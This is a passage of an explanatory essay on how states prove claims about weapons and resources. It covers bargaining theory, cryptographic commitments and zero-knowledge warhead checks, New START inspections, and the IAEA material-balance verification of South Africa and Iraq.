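# Proving that declared weapons and computing power are real without revealing their secrets

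## What a proof of capability has to show

Capability verification means checking a party's claims about its own weapons, forces or other resources when the checker has reason to doubt them. The party making the claims is the host, and the party checking them is the inspector. Most of the practical experience comes from arms control, where states that agree to limit their weapons want to confirm that the other side complies. The same problem arises when two rivals want to avoid a fight by predicting who would win and dividing the stakes accordingly.

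Rivals can have reason to accept a prediction of a war's outcome instead of fighting, because war is costly and a settlement can leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two players bargaining over $100. Either can choose war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, let p be A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs of war as shares of the prize. If neither side is risk-seeking, both prefer war less than any settlement that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. This range is c_A + c_B wide, so such a settlement exists whenever war is costly.

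Bargaining can fail when the two sides disagree about p. If each is sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. The same happens if each puts its own chances at 75 percent, because each then holds out for $55. An agreed prediction would solve this by giving both sides the same p. But a simulator calculates p from inputs such as how many aircraft and how much fuel each side has. Suppose the true figures give even odds, but A inflates its own until the simulator returns 70 percent. If B believes the result, B values war at $10 instead of $30, and A can push for almost $90 instead of almost $70 without adding any aircraft. If B suspects the figures are inflated, B rejects the prediction and the two sides again have no agreed p. Any scheme for settling conflicts by simulation, including those proposed for AI systems, has to deal with this problem.

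Fearon's explanation of why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway rests largely on the same point. Leaders have private information about their forces and their willingness to fight. Both sides would gain by sharing it, since that would reveal deals they both prefer to war. But each side also wants a good deal, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its strength and sometimes to hide it. In Fearon's model, costless statements therefore change nothing. If A demanded less whenever B sounded tough, B would sound tough regardless of its actual strength or resolve, so A would learn nothing from B's words. Costly signals such as mobilising troops do carry information, but the effective ones tend to create a real risk of war.

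A better bargaining procedure would probably not solve this problem. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay proved results that hold for every bargaining procedure in which either side can walk away from the outcome. When the sides are uncertain only about each other's costs of fighting, some procedures never end in war. When they are uncertain about relative strength and the costs of fighting are fairly low, every procedure leaves some chance of war unless an outsider pays the parties to settle. Neither side in this model can back up its statements with evidence, which a proof of capability would provide. But accurate figures for today's forces would do little about Fearon's other main cause of war, which is that a state may be unable to bind itself to keep a bargain once the balance of power shifts. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to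 war* gives that cause more weight than private information in the run-up to superintelligent AI.

### At least, and no more than

A possession claim is a claim to have at least a stated amount of something. A general who drives 100 tanks past foreign officers has gone a long way towards proving possession of 100 tanks, provided the officers can tell real tanks from decoys and don't count any tank twice. Any other tanks the general has make no difference to the claim.

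A completeness claim is a claim to have no more than what was declared. If a state has promised to keep at most 100 tanks, a parade of its tanks is almost no evidence that it has kept the promise, because the parade would look the same if another 50 tanks stood in a barn. The inspector needs access to every place where a tank could be, or some reason to think that a hidden tank would be detected.

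How hard it is to prove a capability depends on the weapon. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares the arms that the great powers tried to limit between the world wars. Battleships were enormous and took years to build, usually in the open where spies could count them, so the Washington and London naval treaties could limit them without inspections. But aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Governments discussed limits on air and land forces at several conferences and never agreed on any.

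Which claim matters depends on whether the host gains by overstating or understating its capability. An agent bargaining over a settlement gets a larger share if it looks stronger, so it gains by overstating. A possession proof prevents this if each side is credited only with what it can prove, and a side that leaves something out reduces its own share. A state under a treaty cap gains by understating, which only a completeness proof will catch. A technique that works well in one setting may be nearly useless in the other.

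If a treaty requires a state to destroy warheads, the state might hand over dummies and, as Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* points out, hide the real ones. The inspector then needs proof that the items offered are genuine and, separately, that there are no others. A bargaining agent can also look strong by concealing a weakness. If it says that none of its brigades is tied down on another border, it is making a completeness claim, even though its purpose is to impress. Strong agents also sometimes prefer to keep a capability secret, because a rival who learns about it can prepare for it.

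### Evidence that helps an attacker

In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. According to Fearon, much of this disagreement came from things only the Japanese knew, including how far a decade of reform had improved their army and how much their intelligence service had learned about Russian weaknesses. Japan was willing to compromise if Russia was. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and an explanation detailed enough to be convincing would have revealed Japan's war plan and reduced its chance of winning.

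Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, one state may secretly arm while another monitors it. A deal can hold only if monitoring is likely enough to catch cheating that the first state is deterred, but doesn't reveal so much that the second would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the first state can safely allow, no level of monitoring will work.

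The model implies that if monitoring revealed nothing useful for fighting, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the other side would see the cheating at once and respond just as it would have without a deal. It therefore loses nothing by trying one, and both sides save the cost of the arms race.

Their historical evidence is mostly what officials wrote and said at the time. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the country's safety depended on keeping this secret. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range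 missiles, then decided it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American plants. Records like these are good evidence that governments worried about the trade-off but weaker evidence that the worry decided the outcome, and other scholars put more weight on domestic politics.

The missile negotiators partly solved this problem. The United States devised a sensor for a production plant that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Cryptographers have general tools for revealing one fact about data while keeping the rest secret, and much of the later work on weapons and computing power borrows from them. These tools would not have helped the Admiralty much, because its secret was the size of the stock, and a public proof of that figure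 would have revealed it.

### Sealing a number

The simplest of these tools is the hash function, a public function that turns any data, from one digit to a whole database, into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing a single character of the input gives a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the fingerprint to the data, or to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

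A host can use a hash function to make a commitment, the digital version of a sealed envelope. Suppose a host has 412 tanks and wants to fix that number today but reveal it next month. Publishing the hash of "412" would not keep the secret, because a rival could quickly hash every number up to 10,000 and find the match. So the host joins 412 to a long random string and publishes the hash of the two together. Cryptographers call this commitment *hiding*, because a rival can't feasibly find the number by guessing. To open it, the host releases the number and the string, and anyone can recompute the hash. The commitment is also *binding*, because to open it as 600 the host would need a different string that gives the same hash, and it has no feasible way to find one.

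Commitments are useful whenever the order of events matters. Two rivals about to enter figures into a simulator can exchange commitments before either opens its own, so neither can change its figures after seeing the other's.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser, in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, use a commitment in an inspection with an information barrier, a device that measures secret properties of an object but shows only pass or fail. If the host supplies the device, the inspector can't be sure that it hasn't been rigged. If the inspector supplies it, the host has to worry that the sequence of passes and fails might encode secrets. In their protocol, the inspector supplies the device and the host runs it in the inspector's presence. The host keeps the results to itself but commits to them, so it can't later change a fail into a pass. It then takes ownership of the device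 and may test it to destruction to look for a leak. Once satisfied that the device hasn't been rigged, the host opens the commitment, which reveals the results to the inspector.

### Convincing without showing

A commitment keeps a number secret until someone opens it, whereas a zero-knowledge proof convinces the inspector that a statement about the secret is true without ever revealing the secret. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. An ordinary proof usually reveals more than the fact it proves. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) gives the example of showing that a number is not prime, where the natural way is to write down its factors, which reveals them to everybody. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by replacing the written argument with a series of random challenges.

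It must have three properties:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the inspector ends up convinced. (This has nothing to do with a completeness claim, despite the name.)
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, the host will fail with high probability, whatever tricks it tries.
- **Zero knowledge:** the inspector learns nothing except that the statement is true.

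Glaser, Barak and Goldston explained this with a game of marbles in a 2014 paper, which Portside's *A New Way to Verify Nuclear Weapons, With Math* quotes. Alice, the host, has two cups that she says hold the same number of marbles, x. She wants to convince Bob, the inspector, that this is true without telling him x. They agree on a total N, say 100. Out of Bob's sight, Alice prepares two buckets that she says hold N − x marbles each. Bob then decides which cup goes into which bucket. After the cups are poured, he counts the marbles in both buckets and accepts Alice's claim if each holds exactly N.

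If Alice is honest and x is 37, both buckets start with 63 marbles, and Bob finds 100 in each however he pairs them with the cups, so the game is complete. Suppose instead that she is lying and the cups hold 37 and 30. She can put 63 marbles in one bucket and 70 in the other. If Bob chooses the pairing she planned for, he counts 100 and 100. If he chooses the other, he counts 107 and 93. No other preparation gives her better odds, because each bucket can reach 100 with only one of two unequal cups. If Bob chooses the pairing by tossing a coin, she escapes detection with probability 1/2.

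Five rounds, with fresh buckets and a fresh toss each time, reduce Alice's chance of cheating undetected to 1/32, or about 3 percent. Ten rounds reduce it to less than one in a thousand. These figures assume that Alice cheats in every round. If she could secretly even up the cups after the first round, she would only have to survive one toss, so Bob needs to test the same two cups, with their contents unchanged, in every round.

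Bob sees 100 and 100 whether x is 37 or 82, so he learns nothing about x. Philippe and colleagues call a physical proof perfectly zero-knowledge if every secret that fits the claim produces observations with the same probabilities. Bob could have written down the result of an honest game before it started, so he can't use his notes to convince anyone else, since he might have made them up. This is awkward for a treaty, where other countries may also want assurance.

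The game protects each player only as long as that player follows the rules. When Alice cheats and loses, the counts of 107 and 93 tell Bob that her cups differ by seven marbles, which is part of what she wanted to hide. Alexander Glaser told Davinroy, in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, that this builds in "a certain deterrent to cheat". It is also a risk for an honest host, because a miscount leaks information in the same way. The buckets serve as commitments, which means that Alice must fill them before Bob chooses and not touch them afterwards, and Bob must not look inside them.

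Possession claims are more often about totals than about equality. *Zero-Knowledge MIPs using Homomorphic Commitment Schemes* (2023) also describes a marble game for totals. Alice wants to show that some of the numbers 1, 4, 5, 7 and 8 add up to 14, without revealing which. For each number she sets out two upside-down cups in random order, one empty and one holding that many marbles. Bob may ask her to lift all the cups, to check that she set them up properly. Or he may ask her to slide one cup from each pair to the edge of the table and tip the contents into a bowl, where he counts 14 marbles without seeing which cups they came from. If no such subset exists, Alice can prepare for one of these requests but not both, so Bob again catches her with probability at least 1/2 in each round.

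The same structure works with numbers alone. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which Alice knows the prime factors of a huge number M. The factors make it easy to take square roots modulo M (working with remainders after division by M), which is otherwise very hard. Bob picks a number W and sends Alice its square, X. Alice picks a random R and sends back R² and X·R². Bob then chooses one of the two and asks for its square root. An impostor can rig the numbers to have one root ready, but having both would mean knowing a root of X. Bob gets no root that he could use to find the factors.

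In that example, mathematics is enough to prove Alice's claim because what she claims to have is itself data. Weapons are different, as Marleau and colleagues found when they reviewed the Princeton plan to play the marble game with warheads, using neutron counts in place of marbles. The game can show that all the items a host presents are alike, but not that they are warheads. The reviewers pointed out that every item could match "an empty container". At least one has to be a reference item that the inspector already accepts as genuine on other grounds. It might have come off a deployed missile, for instance, with seals and surveillance to show that nobody has swapped it since.

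The sealed figure of 412 tanks has the same weakness. The host can't change it to 600 next month, but it could have entered 600 at the start, and the commitment would have been just as valid. The number is evidence of real tanks only if someone has counted them or measured them with an instrument the host could not fool.

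## New START: counting missiles and warheads by inspection

American and Russian inspectors did this kind of counting under New START, a treaty signed in 2010 and in force from February 2011 to February 2026. It capped strategic nuclear weapons, the long-range ones each country would use against the other's territory. These are intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on land, ballistic missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. Article II of the *New START Treaty* limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not. A launcher here is a silo, a submarine's launch tube, or a vehicle that carries and fires a missile. A missile is deployed if it is in a launcher.

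All three limits are caps, so each country was claiming that its declaration left nothing out, and each had a reason to understate. A country could cheat by putting more warheads on a missile than it declared, or by leaving missiles out of the declaration. Inspections were good at catching overloaded missiles, but finding undeclared ones depended mostly on bookkeeping and satellites.

### Declarations, tags and satellites

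Each side gave the other a database listing its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations. It updated the database twice a year and sent a notification whenever certain entries changed. According to the Arms Control Association, the two countries had exchanged more than 14,700 notifications by February 2018, or almost six a day.

Every missile and bomber also had a unique serial number, which the host applied with its own technology and could not change afterwards. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* contains the detailed rules. The host had to repeat a deployed missile's number on or near its launcher, and inspectors could read it when they picked that missile for a check. The number proved little by itself, since the host made the tag, but it tied each missile to one line of the database. If inspectors found a missile whose number wasn't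 in the database, or one that should have been at another base, the host would have to explain why. Without the numbers, the host could have said that any unexpected missile was a declared one that had just moved.

The treaty also restricted where weapons could be. Deployed ICBM launchers had to stay at ICBM bases. Spare missiles were allowed only at certain kinds of facility, and any moved between facilities had to arrive within 30 days. A missile anywhere else was a violation, even if the country's total was below the cap. This made cheating easier to recognise, but the other side still had to find the missile, and its inspectors could visit only currently or formerly declared sites. Elsewhere, each side relied on what the treaty calls national technical means, chiefly satellites. Both promised not to interfere with these or hide missiles from them, although they could keep using weather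 shelters and their usual covers at ICBM bases.

Some of the information in the database, such as the coordinates of every silo, would help an attacker. But silos are large and don't move, so the other side's satellites could probably find them anyway. The two governments agreed to keep coordinates and identifiers from the public, though either could publish the totals.

Each side could also carry out 18 inspections a year, according to a State Department summary of the treaty. Ten of these, called Type One, were for bases with deployed weapons. The other eight, called Type Two, were for visiting sites with only non-deployed weapons and for confirming that the host had converted or destroyed weapons it no longer counted.

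### One warhead count

Suppose American inspectors want to check a missile at a Russian ICBM base. They fly to an agreed airport and, within four hours of landing, tell their escorts in writing which base they will inspect. Within another hour, Russia must freeze the base. It can't take missiles away, open closed silo doors, or start adding or removing warheads.

The escorts declare how many warheads each missile carries, and then the inspectors choose one missile. As in the marble game, the check would be worthless if the host could change the load after hearing the choice, so the freeze stays in place at the chosen silo until the inspectors arrive.

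The inspectors first confirm that they are at the right silo, using a satellite navigation receiver. The host supplies the receiver and could have rigged it, so the inspectors can test it beforehand at two places with known coordinates, one of which they pick, and then seal it in a case until they reach the silo. The reading has to match the declared position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude (12 seconds of latitude is about 370 metres).

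The inspectors then watch the silo door open, normally from within 50 metres. They can keep the silo's upper edge in continuous view until the missile's front section is ready for viewing or has left the silo. The escorts must show that any vehicle or container entering or leaving the area has no re-entry vehicles inside. The treaty counts a missile's warheads by counting its re-entry vehicles, the cones that each carry a warhead back down through the atmosphere.

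If the host chooses to take the front section to a separate building, the inspectors can look inside the transport vehicle before the host uses it, follow it to the building and search the room before work starts. One subgroup may also look into the silo, for up to three minutes each, to make sure that the whole front section has come off. Technicians can then remove the shroud (the nose cap over the warheads) out of the inspectors' sight, while the inspectors watch or seal the exits. These steps form a chain of custody, the use of seals and surveillance to show that nobody swapped an object between two checks.

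The host may also cover each cone, since its exact shape could reveal something about the design. Inspectors see the covers before the technicians fit them, and can measure the rigid ones. This makes it hard to hide two cones under one cover.

Each inspector then has up to 15 minutes to view the covered front section from within five metres and count the cones. If the host declared three and the inspectors see three, the missile passes. Afterwards, the inspectors check the room again in case the technicians left a cone elsewhere.

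A front section can also carry objects that aren't warheads. To keep these out of the count, the host may use a neutron detector to show that they are not nuclear. The escorts take two background readings well away from the missile and average them to get B. An object passes if its own average reading is no higher than B + 4√B. If B is 100 counts, the threshold is 140. Random counts that average 100 typically vary by about 10, so a non-nuclear object would very rarely exceed 140 by chance.

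This test can show that an object is not a warhead, but no step in the inspection shows that a covered cone contains one. The treaty didn't need such a step, because a host that passed off an empty cone as a warhead would only use up part of its own allowance. A side that wanted to look strong would have reason to use empty cones, and inspectors following the same rules would count them as warheads. Detecting them requires a test of the warhead itself, such as Princeton's zero-knowledge comparison.

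### How much ten visits can catch

Ten visits a year is a small number compared with several hundred deployed missiles. But the host doesn't know in advance which missiles the inspectors will choose, so a host that cheats still runs some risk of being caught.

Suppose that 10 percent of the host's missiles carry more warheads than declared, and that inspectors check one randomly chosen missile per visit. Each visit has a 90 percent chance of finding a properly loaded missile. The chance that ten visits all do so is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the chance of catching at least one violation is about 65 percent. In general, if a share f of the missiles is overloaded, n visits catch at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n.

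| Share of missiles overloaded | 10 visits (one year) | 20 visits (two years) | 50 visits (five years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% |

A host that cheats on 1 percent of its missiles will probably evade detection by sample inspections for years, but it gains little. With 400 missiles and two extra warheads on each overloaded one, it would have eight more warheads than it declared. Cheating on 10 percent would give it 80 more, about 5 percent of the treaty limit, but it would probably be caught within a year.

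Real inspections would do somewhat worse than the table shows. The limit of ten inspections covered all bases with deployed weapons, so each visit to a bomber base left one fewer for missiles. At a submarine base, inspectors could choose only among the boats in port. But inspectors could also pick a missile because it looked suspicious, which may work better than choosing at random.

The larger limitation is that inspectors draw their sample from the host's own list. If the host has hidden 50 missiles in a forest, no number of visits to declared silos will find them. This isn't a problem when checking a claim to possess missiles, because every false entry is on the list. If a side declares 400 missiles to impress a rival and 40 of them don't exist, ten random visits have the same 65 percent chance of finding a false entry. Random inspection is therefore better suited to checking a bargaining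 agent's claims than to checking compliance with a treaty cap, provided the inspectors can recognise a dummy.

### What the official count leaves out

Even a perfectly verified treaty count can be a poor measure of strength. Under Article III, for example, each deployed heavy bomber counts as one warhead, however many nuclear weapons it can carry. Sixty bombers that can each carry 12 would add 60 to a country's official total but could deliver 720. Inspectors at an air base check how many nuclear weapons are on a bomber, but what they find doesn't change the total.

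This rule does not apply to missiles, although some accounts of the treaty mistakenly extend it to them. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that the count for missiles is the number of re-entry vehicles actually on them, so a missile with four counts as four warheads.

START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, instead credited every missile of a given type with the same number of warheads, and inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more than that. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the United States reported more than 5,900 deployed warheads under START I rules in July 2009, when the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200. The gap came from the counting rule, not from false reporting. A simulator that treated the treaty figure as the actual count would have shown more than twice as many deployed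 American warheads as there were.

New START also left out warheads in storage. The American and Russian stockpiles each hold more than 5,000 warheads, over three times the treaty limit, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A country may be able to load some of its stored warheads onto missiles that now carry fewer than they could, which would raise its deployed total without new missiles. The treaty did not cover short-range nuclear weapons either. Each side had to list its spare missiles in the database, but the treaty did not limit them.

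When the limits took effect in February 2018, the two governments announced that Russia had 1,444 warheads and 527 deployed missiles and bombers, and the United States had 1,350 and 652. Russia had more warheads but fewer missiles and bombers, so the totals are little help in judging which side was stronger. A simulator would need much more information to predict a war, such as what the bombers were carrying and how quickly each side could load its spare warheads.

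### Watching the factory gate

Earlier treaties also had inspectors stationed permanently at missile factories. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. To help enforce the ban, American inspectors monitored the gates of a plant in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk plant made a permitted missile with a stage much like one in a banned missile, and the sensor described earlier was meant to distinguish the two.

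START I kept inspectors at the gates of plants that made mobile ICBMs, which are much harder for satellites to count than silos. The State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* sets out the rules, and its annexes include size criteria. A car or a small crate could leave uninspected because no missile covered by the treaty would fit inside.

A visit to a silo checks one declared missile on one day, whereas monitoring the gate of a missile plant shows every missile that the plant adds to the host's stock. If the two sides agree on how many missiles existed at the start, they can add those that leave the plant and subtract those that the host destroys or fires. The result is an upper bound on today's total, which directly supports a completeness claim. This method fails if the host had a secret stock before the monitoring began or has a secret second factory,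 though building a secret missile factory is much harder than hiding a missile.

New START had no permanent monitors. A new missile came under the treaty when it first left the factory, and inspectors relied on the host country to tag and report it. The Congressional Research Service report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* attributes the differences from START I partly to a wish for a cheaper, simpler system and partly to changes in relations between the two countries. In return, each side received a declared warhead number for every deployed missile, which START I had not provided. Inspectors could check that number directly, but they had weaker evidence about how many missiles there were.

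### The record

For its first nine years the system worked much as intended. The Arms Control Association counted 252 inspections by February 2018, which equals seven years at the maximum of 36 a year for the two countries together, so both seem to have used their full allowance. Inspections continued despite disputes, which the two countries could take to the treaty's joint commission. In 2018, for example, Russia's Foreign Ministry complained about how the United States had converted some Trident II submarine launchers and B-52H bombers.

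Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. The two countries kept exchanging data and notifications, even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet*, Russia blocked inspections of its facilities that August and postponed a meeting of the joint commission in November. The United States declared Russia in violation in January 2023, and on 21 February Russia announced it was suspending the treaty.

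Russia then stopped sending the required data and notifications. The United States responded by withholding its own, according to *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, a timeline from the nuclear security non-profit NTI. In January 2025 the State Department (2025) reported that it could not certify Russia's compliance.

The counting methods had not failed, but every step of an inspection needs the host's cooperation, from landing rights to opening the silo door, and Russia withdrew it. By the time the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, neither country's inspectors had counted the other's warheads for nearly six years. Satellites could still count silos, but not the warheads on the missiles inside. Verified figures go out of date, so anyone using them in a simulator needs inspections to continue through political crises, when its predictions would matter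 most.

In September 2025, Russia proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired. The United States never took up the offer. U.S. officials have called for a new agreement that includes China. AP noted that China has less reason to accept limits, since its arsenal of just over 600 warheads is far smaller than those of the other two countries.

The presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. In their joint declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The declaration sets no limits and does not mention inspections. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders announced no plans for arms-control talks and set no timetable for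 the dialogue.

China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. In a possible sign of movement, Xi Jinping's statement before the meeting did not repeat that condition, as Xiaodon Liang noted in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But the day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters there were no grounds for saying formal talks would begin, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

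## South Africa and Iraq: proving that nothing is hidden

New START let each side keep hundreds of declared missiles and left the search for undeclared ones mostly to satellites. In the 1990s, South Africa and Iraq each had to support a stronger completeness claim: that a secret weapons programme was over and nothing remained of it. South Africa satisfied its inspectors within about three years. Iraq had destroyed nearly all its banned weapons by the end of 1991, but the United States and Britain still didn't believe this when they invaded in 2003. Much of the difference arose because South Africa had kept its records and wanted to be believed.

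### The material balance

Uranium and plutonium are in one respect easier to check than missiles. A plant can't ship out more than it takes in, so inspectors can compare the two. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear plants, does this with a material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships out 990 kg and has 204 kg left at the end. Then 6 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, or it may be stuck in the pipes. It may not be missing, because all four figures come from imperfect measurements.

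Say the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 kg, or half a percent of the plutonium handled in a year. Even an honest plant will then usually be a few kilograms out. The inspectors have to choose a threshold for raising the alarm, and if they accept a false alarm at an honest plant one year in twenty, the threshold is 1.645 × 5, or about 8.2 kg. The missing 6 kg would pass. For a real loss to cross the threshold 95 percent of the time, it has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher:

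smallest loss detected with 95% probability = (1.645 + 1.645) × 5 ≈ 16.5 kg

The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. The host could take about twice that amount before the inspectors could count on noticing, and they would miss a loss of exactly 8 kg about half the time.

More years of data help if each year's measurement errors are independent, because the errors partly cancel out. If the host takes 8 kg a year for four years, the theft totals 32 kg, but the standard deviation of the total error is only 10 kg. That gives inspectors a 94 percent chance of catching the theft, though by then the host has enough for four bombs. If the same faulty scale causes the error every year, the errors grow as fast as the theft, and the chance stays at about half. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which can show that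 nobody moved the material even when the scales are too imprecise to detect a theft.

Like monitoring at a missile factory's gate, a material balance misses secret plants, just as it would miss undeclared AI chips.

### South Africa's old records

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction. By early September 1991, technicians had melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that had produced it. South Africa then signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA and in October handed over an inventory of its nuclear material, without mentioning that some of the uranium had come from bombs. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete.

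For uranium, the inspectors could do a material balance on uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, which makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a product with a higher share of uranium-235 and a depleted remainder with a lower share. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the amount in the feed must equal the total in the product and the remainder. Inspectors who know how much went in and how much is left in the depleted uranium can calculate how much enriched uranium there should be.

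The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes the first check. South Africa offered the operating records of its pilot enrichment plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium. When the inspectors said this wasn't enough, it added accounting records, past flows of material and data on electricity use since 1980. The rules required it to keep such records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors checked some at random, looked closely at periods when production had risen or fallen, and analysed samples of the uranium. The electricity data were useful because a secret production run would have used power, so anyone hiding one would have had to falsify several sets of records consistently.

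The balance showed what the inspectors called an "apparent discrepancy" at the pilot plant, and another at a larger plant that made low-enriched fuel for a power station. Managers at the pilot plant had measured the valuable product carefully but had no formal system for checking measurements of the depleted uranium, which they considered nearly worthless. In 100 tonnes of depleted uranium, misjudging the share of uranium-235 by 0.02 percentage points shifts the balance by 20 kg, close to the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA sets as the significant quantity for highly enriched uranium.

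South Africa withheld the shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect the identity of its suppliers. The inspectors nonetheless "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete, because the other records agreed with each other and with the declared production.

In March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. Inspectors had already visited the Kalahari Desert site where South Africa had once prepared to test one. In 1992 they reported finding a corrugated metal building with a concrete ramp on the floor, and no evidence of nuclear testing. No test had taken place, but their report doesn't mention the two test shafts that South Africa had dug there in the 1970s. The inventory was still accurate, because it included the uranium from the bombs. An inspector can apparently confirm how much material a host has without knowing what the host has been doing with it.

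After the announcement, the inspectors also had to find out whether all the bomb uranium had been returned. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), they compared the Atomic Energy Corporation's accounts with those of Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the bombs, and concluded that all the uranium had been returned. They also matched identification numbers on surviving bomb parts to the logbooks Armscor kept during construction.

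Meanwhile the inspectors went through thousands more operating records from the pilot plant. These explained much of the discrepancy there, and the inspectors judged the rest to be within normal uncertainty. They also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, given its equipment and the time it had spent shut down. This estimate was consistent with the declared amount, and it was valuable because it didn't depend on the poorly measured depleted uranium.

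In September 1993 the discrepancy at the larger plant was still unexplained, though the inspectors had given it lower priority because the plant was designed for low-enriched uranium. South Africa had no records of the natural and depleted uranium it had used in experimental devices, which it had regarded as ordinary metal. It had also destroyed most of the programme's classified documents by the day before de Klerk's speech. Neither IAEA report gives the discrepancies in kilograms, so outsiders can't tell how many bombs' worth of material they might represent.

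The inspectors themselves recommended destroying some of the remaining evidence. Bomb parts and drawings could confirm South Africa's account, but they could also help others build a bomb. The inspectors advised South Africa to keep the archive for three more months in case they had further questions, and then to destroy it.

To rule out secret plants, the inspectors relied on being allowed to visit any site they asked for and on having no information that pointed to such a plant. According to South African History Online, the agency confirmed in August 1994 that South Africa had dismantled all six bombs and the unfinished seventh. This was a judgement that the evidence fitted the declaration, and it depended on South Africa's unusual cooperation. A speaker in an account published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, recalls that the agency could assess whether the declaration was complete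 only because South Africa had kept 15 years of records.

### Iraq destroys its weapons and the evidence

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and missiles with a range above 150 km. Iraq could not freely export oil until it complied. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and a new body called UNSCOM ran the others.

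Iraq declared some of its chemical weapons and missiles and hid its biological and nuclear programmes. It expected the sanctions to be short and the inspections to be weak. When the inspections proved thorough, Saddam Hussein ordered the secret destruction of many undeclared weapons in July 1991. Iraq did not properly document the destruction, so it lost the best evidence that the weapons were gone. In a material balance, this is like claiming a large removal that nobody measured.

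In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq was afraid of what he might reveal, so it admitted to a much larger biological programme than it had declared. It also led UN officials to boxes of weapons documents on Kamel's chicken farm, as if he had hidden them there, but soldiers had just delivered them after burning about a quarter of the collection. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as though someone had thrown dirt on them to make them look old.

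The documents were a real disclosure, but they also proved that Iraq had been lying for four years. UNSCOM began looking more for documents than for weapons, and searched places connected with the regime's most senior members. Iraqi officials concluded that admitting things only brought more scrutiny.

One of these searches led to a dispute about a material balance. In July 1998 an inspector at air force headquarters found a document on how many chemical weapons Iraq had used in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Iraqi officials took it from the inspector. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspections in 2002–03, later told the Security Council that the document listed 13,000 chemical bombs as dropped, whereas Iraq had declared 19,500. If the document was right, 6,500 bombs were unaccounted for. Iraq might still have had them, or the discrepancy might have come from bad wartime bookkeeping.

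Laboratory tests did not settle matters either. American tests on fragments of destroyed missile warheads found traces of the nerve agent VX, which Iraq said it had never put in a weapon. Later tests in French and Swiss laboratories were inconclusive.

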